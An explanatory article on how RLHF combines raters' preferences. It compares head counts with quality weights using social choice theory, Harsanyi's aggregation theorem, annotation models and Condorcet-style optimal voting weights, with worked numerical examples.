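# Weighting human preferences by quality or counting heads in AI alignment

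## How do many people's preferences become one training signal?

Developers train large language models partly on human judgements. A person called a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices shape how the model answers everyone else. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard tool of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

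*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that its raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Any training method has to turn conflicting answers like these into a single signal. A head count gives every rater the same weight. The alternative is to give each rater a quality weight, a number that depends on how good the developer thinks their judgement is. Similar disputes about voting are much older than AI, and many of the tools for analysing this one come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

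### From comparisons to behaviour

Training starts with people comparing responses. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Other projects collect rankings. OpenAI's raters, for example, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, according to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

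The developer next fits a reward model, which takes a request and an output and returns one number. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer on top that produces the score, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The raters supply choices and no numbers, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers output $y$ to output $y'$ is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

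$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice of $y^+$ over $y^-$ adds a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$. The penalty is about 0.11 if the current scores give the rater's choice a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if they give it 10%. Every label pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down. The size of the push equals the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, so surprising labels move the scores most.

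The final step trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. At the ideal optimum, an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. With $\beta = 10$, a lead of only 0.3 points multiplies the odds between two outputs by about twenty. A narrow result among the raters can therefore become a lopsided pattern of behaviour. (Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and apply a similar logistic loss to the language model itself.)

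The reward model never receives the rater's identity as an input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the consequence with an imaginary assistant for college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customer feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who depend on it.

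### Where a weight enters

A developer who wants raters to count unequally can multiply each rater's part of the penalty by a weight. Let $D_k$ be the comparisons that rater $k$ judged, $n_k$ their number and $w_k$ the rater's weight. For requests $x_i$ and a reward model with parameters $\theta$, the weighted Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_k \frac{w_k}{n_k} \sum_{i \in D_k} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+)-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

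In a head count, all the weights $w_k$ are equal, and their common value does not affect which scores minimise the loss.

The standard loss omits the division by $n_k$ and adds up the penalties over one pool of comparisons, which amounts to setting $w_k$ in proportion to $n_k$. A rater who supplies 500 labels therefore counts fifty times as much as one who supplies ten. In the dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Averaging within each rater first, then across raters, removes the imbalance, though it may not change the results much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one of its summary statistics both ways, and the two versions differ by less than one point in every category.

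Quality weights can apply to whole comparisons as well as to individual raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater, uses the scores to infer which output is better, and then scales the loss for the whole comparison according to how much the reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the agreement value is about 0.03, on a scale where unanimity is 1. The multiplier computed from this value never falls below one half, so even a badly split comparison still has a substantial effect on training.

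*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) places a factor inside the logistic function instead, so that rater $k$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b_k(r(y)-r(y')))$. The factor $b_k$ describes how closely the rater's choices follow the scores, whereas a weight outside the logarithm only sets how much a label counts, whatever the reason. If $b_k$ is zero, the rater chooses at random and the labels carry no information. A negative $b_k$ would make each choice evidence for the output the rater rejected, which no positive weight on the loss can do.

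Developers can also weight whole sources of data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies such weights to reward modelling, where another language model often provides the labels.

### Equal weights, different winners

Suppose 100 raters judge three outputs to one prompt. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. Sixty raters therefore prefer A to both B and C, and all 100 prefer B to C. With each rater counted once, A may seem the obvious winner.

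The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the fit ranks outputs by their Borda scores, which come from a voting rule. An output's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other outputs. A wins 60% of raters against both B and C, so it scores 0.60. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it scores 0.70. C scores 0.20.

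The theorem holds because, at the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each output's score cancel. This happens only when the output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score. The predicted average rises with the fitted score along the same curve for every output, so fitted scores and Borda scores rank the outputs in the same order.

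In the example, fixing A's score at 0 gives B a score of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. These scores imply that A beats B only 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time, although 60% of the raters chose A in each comparison. The fit allows these errors because it only requires them to average out. With $\beta = 10$, the policy step would then multiply B's odds against A by about twenty.

B wins because no rater ranks it last, while forty raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and they report the classic complaint that it helps bland answers beat distinctive ones. Whether B is the better result depends on what the rankings mean. A developer who wants an answer that few people find bad has some reason to prefer B, but one who thinks a majority should decide each contest does not.

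The theorem also requires that the comparisons cover all pairs evenly and that each output be free to take any score. A real reward model computes every score from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fitted reward model that is linear in fixed features of the outputs can rank one output above another even when every rater prefers the second. Borda is best understood as the rule the loss tends towards when the reward model is flexible enough.

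Many developers process the labels before fitting. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes it as standard to train only on the output that most raters preferred in each comparison. In the example, the data would then record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, but not the margins. Xiao and colleagues show that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such data gives the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first.

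| Rule and weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |
| Copeland, equal weights (contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda, the sixty count double | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | A |

So "count everyone equally" can describe several different rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which 23 voters have equal weight but three familiar voting rules each pick a different winner.

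Xiao and colleagues point out that the two training procedures coincide when each pair of outputs receives only one label, which they think is usual because extra labels cost money. The formulas do coincide in that case, but a single label is weak evidence of what most raters prefer. In the example, a randomly chosen rater would label B better than A four times in ten. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts may also average such labels, bringing the result back closer to Borda.

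It is also unclear how well reward models capture the size of a majority when developers keep all the labels. In theory, a 60–40 split between two outputs should produce a small gap between their scores. But *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models, even when trained on every rater's label, gave contested pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed.

Unequal weights can change the winner even under the same rule. If each of the sixty counts double, they hold 75% of the total weight. A's Borda score rises to 0.75 and B's falls to 0.625, so A wins. Any weight above 4/3 for each of the sixty is enough to put A ahead. Under the Copeland rule, the same weights don't change the winner, because A was already winning its contests. A developer would have to give each of the forty a weight above 1.5 for B to win. Here, taking majority votes first has the same effect on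 the winner as a moderate quality weight in favour of the sixty, though few people would think of it as favouring anyone.

### What unequal weights give up

Borda and Copeland with equal weights are both what social choice theorists call anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same whenever raters trade preferences. Formally, $f(\succ_1,\dots,\succ_n) = f(\succ_{\pi(1)},\dots,\succ_{\pi(n)})$ for every reordering $\pi$ of the $n$ raters, where $\succ_k$ is the preference of rater $k$, so only the number of people behind each ranking matters. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) prove that a smooth version of the Copeland rule is anonymous because its loss is an average of terms of the same form, one per label. The same argument applies to the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

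When raters label different numbers of comparisons, that loss is anonymous only in a weak sense. Renaming the raters in a pooled dataset changes nothing, since the names do not enter the formula. But the result can change if a rater with 500 labels and a rater with ten swap opinions and keep their workloads. Full anonymity requires raters to judge the same comparisons, or at least enough evenly spread data that dividing by $n_k$ gives them equal influence.

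Weighting raters by quality deliberately gives up anonymity, since the result depends on who holds each view as well as on how many people do. Suppose the original sixty raters in the example have double weight, and some of them trade rankings with members of the forty while everyone keeps their own weight. After each trade, sixty people still rank A first and forty still rank B first. A still wins under Borda after thirteen trades, but the fourteenth makes B the winner.

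Weighting raters by their scores on a published test can preserve a weaker form of anonymity. Two raters with the same score are interchangeable, and if two raters swap both their preferences and their scores, the result stays the same. The rule ignores names but still depends on whatever the test measures. A screening test during hiring works the same way with cruder weights, one for raters who pass and zero for those who fail, so a head count of the remaining raters is anonymous only among them.

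## Are raters supplying evidence or exercising a right to a say?

Whether giving up anonymity is a loss depends on what the raters are there to do. They may be like witnesses, whom a court believes more if they are reliable, or like voters, who get one ballot each however well informed they are. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity, a standard democratic norm, should apply to feedback for AI systems. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), offers a way to decide. It separates three jobs that a rater might be doing, and the case for quality weights is different for each.

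### Three jobs for a rater

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. The best rater is the one who most often picks what the designers would have picked, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project under this model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

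Under the evidence model, raters give the designers information they lack. Some labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, and these require raters with relevant knowledge. Others are evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. For these, designers need either a representative group or people who are unusually good at judging what others think.

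Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the wider public. Their labels give the designers a reason to act even if nobody can show that the labels are correct. Coyne doubts that a single crowdworker could have this authority. He thinks a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

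Coyne's advice on selection, checking and aggregation follows from these jobs, and so does the kind of unequal weight that each could justify.

| Raters' job | Whom to select | How to check labels | How to combine labels | Possible reason for unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Agreement with the designers or with each other | Usually a yes-or-no result | Closeness to the designers |
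| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with each other | Usually a yes-or-no result | Accuracy |
| Give evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Agreement is a poor test | The share of people holding each view | Correcting a lopsided sample |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Agreement is a poor test | Majority rule, as a starting point | Protecting minority groups |

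Disagreement means something different in the two kinds of evidence. If five pharmacists check a dose and one dissents, somebody is wrong, and the majority view is a reasonable estimate of the truth. If five members of the public judge a joke and one finds it offensive, they can all be right, and the result to report is that 20% were offended. Removing the raters who disagree most with the others may improve the pharmacists' data, but it damages the data on the joke.

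Unequal weights can also be used to make every member of the public count the same. Suppose people under 35 make up 70% of the raters but only 40% of the population. A weight of 4/7 for each younger rater and 2 for each older one restores the population's proportions. These are not quality weights, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement being better.

### Which jobs can go together

Coyne calls mixing authority and extension inconsistent. Authority requires raters to be independent, and a developer removes that independence by selecting them for agreeing with the company, training them on worked examples and overriding them when they stray. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters cannot aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. The exception is when the designers only want to track the truth or the community's view, in which case the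 developer should select raters for their ability to do that.

Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts choose jurors. But a rater who has to both seek the truth and represent a constituency may find that the two roles conflict.

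Coyne finds real projects that mix the jobs without making this explicit. OpenAI instructed raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could read this as a request for company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little, though he has no experiment testing this.

Coyne's remedy is to split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and aggregation rule. A better aggregation formula would not be enough, because the confusion starts when developers recruit and instruct the raters. He would treat ratings of factual accuracy as evidence about the facts, and ratings of offensiveness as evidence about the community. He leaves style mainly to the designers, because the model is their product. Representatives of the public would decide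 whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but he thinks that whether to answer or refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy.

Each extra dimension requires more labels and computing power. Coyne cites work in which labels for separate aspects of an answer outperformed overall labels, but he leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against each other. A developer still has to decide how much tone matters compared with accuracy, which again raises the question of whose judgement should settle it.

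A similar distinction appears in the debate over epistocracy, a system in which political power depends on knowledge. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides objections to expert rule over alignment into instrumental objections, that it would have worse consequences, such as deeper inequality, and non-instrumental objections, that it would be a form of domination even if the consequences were good. Evidence that experts judge more accurately can answer the instrumental objections but not the non-instrumental ones. The non-instrumental objections have little force for questions like the correct dose of a drug, because a patient isn't dominated when a pharmacist's estimate counts for more than a layperson's.

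### A weighted sum with no weights supplied

Welfare economics has a formal counterpart to this distinction, which starts from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each person $i$ has a utility function $U_i$, which measures how much they want each outcome, and that they rank gambles by expected utility. A moral observer also ranks gambles by expected utility, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum:

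$$W = \sum_i \beta_i U_i + \gamma$$

The indifference condition ensures that $W$ depends only on the list of individual utilities. Expected utility ensures that the value of a 50–50 gamble between two options is halfway between the values of those options, both for each person and for the observer. A function that preserves all these halfway values has to be linear.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites this result to justify scoring a model's behaviour by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but leaves the weights for someone else to choose.

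Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) explains that its conditions even allow zero or negative weights. The weights become positive if the observer must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. To make them equal, d'Aspremont and Mongin need a separate anonymity axiom, so they assume equality from the start.

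The economist Amartya Sen argued that results of this kind have little ethical significance. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. Their defence gives the sum more moral meaning, but it doesn't determine whose utility should count for more.

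It isn't clear what equal weights would mean. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, cites a long-standing criticism that the weights cannot be separated from the scale of each person's utility. Multiplying a person's utility $U_i$ by ten and dividing their weight $\beta_i$ by ten leaves every ranking the same.

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, so the consistency of those choices sets the scale of the person's utilities. Suppose one rater picks output A over B 95% of the time, and another picks B over A 73% of the time. Their utility gaps are about 2.9 and 1.0, so with equal weights the first rater has almost three times as much influence on this comparison. A utilitarian may welcome that if consistency reflects strength of feeling. But if it reflects careful reading, the supposedly equal weights give careful raters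 more influence, which is a way of weighting by quality.

### When people agree for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's framework also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, drop this assumption and use a duel to show what goes wrong. Two gentlemen can fight or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, each expects $0.85 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 5 = 0.10$ from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

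Their probabilities cannot both be right, since only one man can win. Every duel gives one of them 1 and the other −5, so if they shared any estimate of who would win, their expected utilities would sum to −4. They agree to fight only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite tastes.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the economist Philippe Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that society need not follow a shared preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He also explains that, under some technical conditions, if society must respect every unanimous preference and maximize expected utility, it has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's utilities, and with a stronger version of the unanimity requirement, no consistent rule exists.

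Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by requiring less. Their condition applies only to choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. If all are indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities $p_0$ and its utility $u_0$ are separate linear combinations of the individual ones:

$$p_0 = \sum_i a_i p_i, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1, \qquad u_0 = \sum_j b_j u_j$$

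The belief weights $a_i$ and the taste weights $b_j$ need not match. The theorem doesn't specify their values, so the belief weights can depend on expertise while the taste weights are equal. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) give a reason for treating the two differently. They hold that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one person is mistaken.

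The formula also shows why a single preference label is not enough. Write $E_i[u_j(y)]$ for the value of output $y$ according to person $i$'s beliefs and person $j$'s tastes. Society's value for $y$ is then

$$V(y) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \, E_i[u_j(y)]$$

which combines one person's knowledge with another's priorities. An ordinary comparison reflects only $E_i[u_i(y)]$, in which each rater's beliefs and tastes come as a package. Any weight on that label raises or lowers both together. To weight them separately, a developer has to ask separate questions, which is what Coyne recommends on other grounds.

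### A question about two drugs

In a hypothetical case, a patient who takes a prescription medicine asks a chatbot whether one dose of a common painkiller is safe. One answer tells the patient to avoid the combination. The other explains that a serious reaction is uncommon, lists the warning signs and leaves the decision to the patient.

Three clinicians estimate the chance of a serious reaction at 0.5%, 1% and 6%. The developer gives them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, based on their records on earlier questions, so the combined estimate is 1.25%. Five patients then state the highest risk at which they would still take the painkiller. The table also shows the risk each patient assumed before hearing from the clinicians.

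| Patient | Highest acceptable risk | Risk the patient assumed | Choice on own assumption | Choice at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | Leave it to the patient | Avoid |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | Avoid | Avoid |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | Avoid | Leave it to the patient |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | Avoid | Leave it to the patient |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | Leave it to the patient | Leave it to the patient |

In a head count of the patients' initial choices, the first answer wins by three to two. When the clinicians' estimate of the risk replaces the patients' own, the second answer wins by three to two, even though no patient has changed their mind about how much risk is acceptable. Patients 1 and 5 originally chose the same answer for different reasons. Patient 5 accepts a fairly high risk, while Patient 1 accepts almost none and wrongly thought the risk was that low.

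Even when the patients' votes on values count equally, whoever sets the weights on the clinicians' beliefs can change the result. If the three clinicians counted equally, their estimate would be 2.5%. Only Patient 5 would still accept the risk, and the first answer would win by four to one.

Adding up the patients' utilities would bring back the problem of scale. Someone who accepts a risk of at most 0.5% regards a serious reaction as 200 times as bad as the pain relief is good. For the other patients the ratios are 100, 50, 50 and 20. If relief is worth one unit to everyone, then at a 1.25% risk the expected losses total 5.25 units and the benefits total 5, so the first answer wins narrowly. If a serious reaction is instead one unit of harm to everyone, the benefits total 0.105 and the expected losses 0.0625, so the second answer wins clearly. Both calculations give the patients equal weight.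 A head count of acceptable risks avoids the choice of unit but leaves out how strongly each patient feels.

Patients can vote separately on tone, again with equal weight. This goes further than Coyne, who would let designers choose the style of their own product, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. On either view, a clinician's record on drug interactions does not justify giving them more say over whether the answer sounds warm or formal. For the patients' votes on acceptable risk to carry authority, the developer needs a representative sample of the people affected rather than five volunteers.

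Averaging the clinicians' estimates is the weakest part of the calculation. Mongin shows why with an urn that contains only a few white balls. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then estimate the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people draw one. Each sees a 5% chance that the other also drew white, so each answers 5%, and every weighted average of their answers is also 5%. But an observer who understands the set-up can work out from these answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

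Clinicians could be in the same position if each knew of a different warning sign. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the 2004 theorem's condition can tie society to a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. Both objections concern how to combine beliefs, and neither weakens the case for handling beliefs and tastes separately. If raters' errors on a yes-or-no question are independent and their accuracy is known, the optimal rule adds up log-odds weights instead of averaging.

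### Is "harmful" a fact or a value?

The drug case divides neatly because risk and tolerance are requested as separate numbers. Developers often ask raters a broader question, such as which answer is more harmful. Coyne argues that harmlessness is not a single quality, and the second answer about the painkiller shows why. Two raters who disagree about whether it is harmful may differ on how many readers will have a reaction or how bad a reaction is. They may also differ on whether a risk that an informed adult accepts counts as harm.

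A developer can't tell from the label which of these disagreements is behind it. A rater who expects a mild reaction in 10% of readers and one who expects a reaction ten times as bad in 1% of them predict the same expected harm. The developer has reason to correct either rater if their numbers are wrong, but if the two differ over values, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

More specific questions solve part of the problem. How many readers would need hospital treatment is a factual question, which can be answered by clinicians or from medical records. How bad that treatment would be is harder to answer because it depends on the patient's circumstances. A week in hospital is worse for someone without sick pay, for example. Mongin's analysis sets aside cases in which the value of an outcome depends on the situation in which it occurs. In those cases, choices alone can't separate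 beliefs from values, because a higher probability with proportionally lower stakes leads to the same decisions.

Credentialed experts may not be the best judges of even the factual part of harm. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Often only the people affected by a decision can anticipate how it will hurt them. A test written by clinicians could therefore give low weight to the raters who know about a side effect or an insult that others overlook. Coyne concludes that variety among raters matters more here than matching the population's proportions. The same reasoning could support giving a small affected group extra weight on grounds of accuracy.

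Some critics doubt that experts' factual claims are free of values. *Economics as a moral science* (2013), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that values are built into some of the basic concepts and assumptions of economics. Its main example is Pareto efficiency, which is closely related to the unanimity conditions behind the theorems above. The clinicians' 1.25% also depends on a value judgment, because it is the chance of a "serious" reaction and somebody had to decide what counts as serious. If the clinicians counted only hospital admissions, while some patients care just as much about a month of stomach pain, the estimate reflects the clinicians' priorities. The developer could reduce this problem by letting patients define the outcomes that matter before clinicians estimate how often they occur.

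Other critics challenge the separation from the opposite side, arguing that values can be mistaken. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard, and calls for a procedure that evaluates preferences and settles conflicts between them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can produce bad ones. It adds that aligning a model to "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it to the preferences of whichever raters the annotation budget happened to cover. A head count of those raters has little claim to authority either.

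The idea that tastes cannot be wrong is plausible for a preference between wine and beer, but much less so for contempt towards a minority. If some moral judgements are better than others, the evidence model could extend to moral questions, and Coyne allows for this. He says the choice between models is effectively metaethical, meaning it depends on what kind of standard, if any, makes a moral judgement correct.

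Moral judgement would still be harder to weight by quality in practice than clinicians' estimates, because a developer can check those estimates against what later happened to patients but has no comparable record for contested moral questions. If the developer decides which moral answers are correct, the raters who agree with the developer will get the highest weights, which amounts to the extension model.

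## If each rater's accuracy were known, how much should each count?

Some questions put to raters have a right answer, such as whether a quoted dose matches the reference book or whether a piece of code runs. For these, a developer can look for the weights that make the combined answer right most often. An exact formula gives those weights if the developer knows each rater's accuracy (the probability that the rater answers correctly) and the raters err independently. Depending on the raters' accuracies, the best rule can be to count heads or to follow a single rater.

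### When a head count works well

The oldest result in this area is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of people answer a yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same accuracy $p$, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent, so one person being right doesn't change the probability that another is (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

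If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Two extra raters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. They rescue a wrong majority if both are right, and spoil a right one if both are wrong. If the group already has $n = 2m+1$ members, the net gain is

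$$\binom{n}{m}\,p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. At 60% accuracy, going from three raters to five adds about 3.5 percentage points.

*More, better or different* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) reviews versions of the theorem that allow raters to differ in accuracy. A very large group with independent errors is still almost always right if its average accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount. But adding raters can now make the majority less accurate. If two raters who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, and all three votes count equally, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time.

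A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between more raters and more careful ones. Arrhenius and Markström model this by assuming each person's accuracy rises linearly from 50% with the time they have. If one rater with all the available time would reach 80%, three raters with a third of the time each would reach 60%, and their majority would be right 64.8% of the time. In this model, the three raters match the single rater only once they all have enough time to become perfect, unless working together makes them learn more than twice as fast. Real learning eventually slows down, so the model probably overstates the single rater's advantage.

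### Deriving the log-odds weight

When raters differ, the best rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $Y$ be the right answer, with $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and let $x_i$ be the answer from rater $i$, whose accuracy is $p_i$. After the developer has seen all the answers $x$, the odds that yes is right are

$$\frac{P(Y=+1\mid x)}{P(Y=-1\mid x)}=\frac{P(Y=+1)}{P(Y=-1)}\times\frac{P(x\mid Y=+1)}{P(x\mid Y=-1)}$$

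If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the first fraction on the right is 1 and drops out. If errors are independent, the other fraction splits into a product with one factor for each rater. Take a rater who answers yes. This happens with probability $p_i$ if yes is right and $1-p_i$ if no is right, so the factor is $p_i/(1-p_i)$. For a rater who answers no, the factor is the other way up. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

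$$\ln\frac{P(Y=+1\mid x)}{P(Y=-1\mid x)}=\sum_i x_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The developer should choose yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. This picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often. Each rater's vote therefore gets the log-odds weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The result is usually called the Nitzan–Paroush rule, after two economists who published it in 1982, although *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) also cites a 1979 proof by Shapley.

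The weight is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. One 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters who all vote the other way, but not six. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the rule reverses the rater's vote. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that a rater who is right 30% of the time is exactly as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, provided the developer knows the rater's accuracy.

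If all raters are equally accurate, their votes should have equal weight, and the best rule is a head count. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this to justify simple majority voting among repeated answers from a single AI model.

Unequal starting odds add a constant to the sum. If 80% of the drug combinations in a dataset are safe, the answer "safe" begins with a lead of 1.39, as if an extra 80% rater always voted for it. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* describes the general rule as a weighted supermajority, with weights that come from the likelihood of each person's input. The rule also covers raters whose accuracy depends on which answer is right. Suppose a cautious rater flags 95% of dangerous combinations but also 30% of safe ones. A warning from this rater should count for $\ln(0.95/0.30) = 1.15$, and an all-clear for $\ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64$.

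### A panel of five

Suppose five raters have accuracies of 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%, and their errors are independent. In a head count, at least three of them must be right. The 90% and 70% raters are both right 63% of the time, in which case one more right answer is enough. Exactly one of them is right 34% of the time, and the panel then needs two right answers from the 60% raters. In the remaining 3% it needs all three. The probability that the majority is right is therefore

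$$0.63\times0.936+0.34\times0.648+0.03\times0.216=0.816$$

The five raters' log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.85, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41. The last four add up to 2.06, which is less than 2.20, so the rater with 90% accuracy decides the result even if everyone else disagrees. The best rule therefore makes this rater a dictator and is right 90% of the time.

The 90% rater only narrowly outweighs the other four, though. When all four disagree with this rater, the odds that the 90% rater is right are 9 to 7.875, or about 53%. This rater would no longer be a dictator if their accuracy were below 88.7%, or if another 60% rater joined the panel. With the added rater, the best rule would be right 90.2% of the time. As Shapley and Grofman explain, a rater's log-odds weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy, but the power to change results also depends on everyone else's weights.

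Shapley and Grofman work through several other panels. The table sets them beside this one, with the percentages of right answers under each rule.

| Raters' accuracies | Head count | Most accurate rater alone | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 81.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| 70%, 60%, 55% | 67.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 70%, 65%, 60% | 71.9% | 70.0% | 71.9% |

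In the panel with two 90% raters, those two decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. In the panels of three, if the weakest rater improves from 55% to 65%, the best rule changes from letting the 70% rater decide everything to a head count, even though the 70% rater is as accurate as before.

Many different weights can produce the same decisions. In the panel with two 90% raters, giving those two 47% each and the others 2% each produces the same decisions as giving them 26% and 16%. A developer therefore doesn't need exact accuracies to find the best rule. Shapley and Grofman add that a simple majority may be close to the best rule in a large group. Twenty copies of the panel of five, voting with equal weights, would be wrong less than once in a thousand questions if all their errors were independent. But developers usually collect only a few labels for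 each comparison, so they can rarely rely on a large group.

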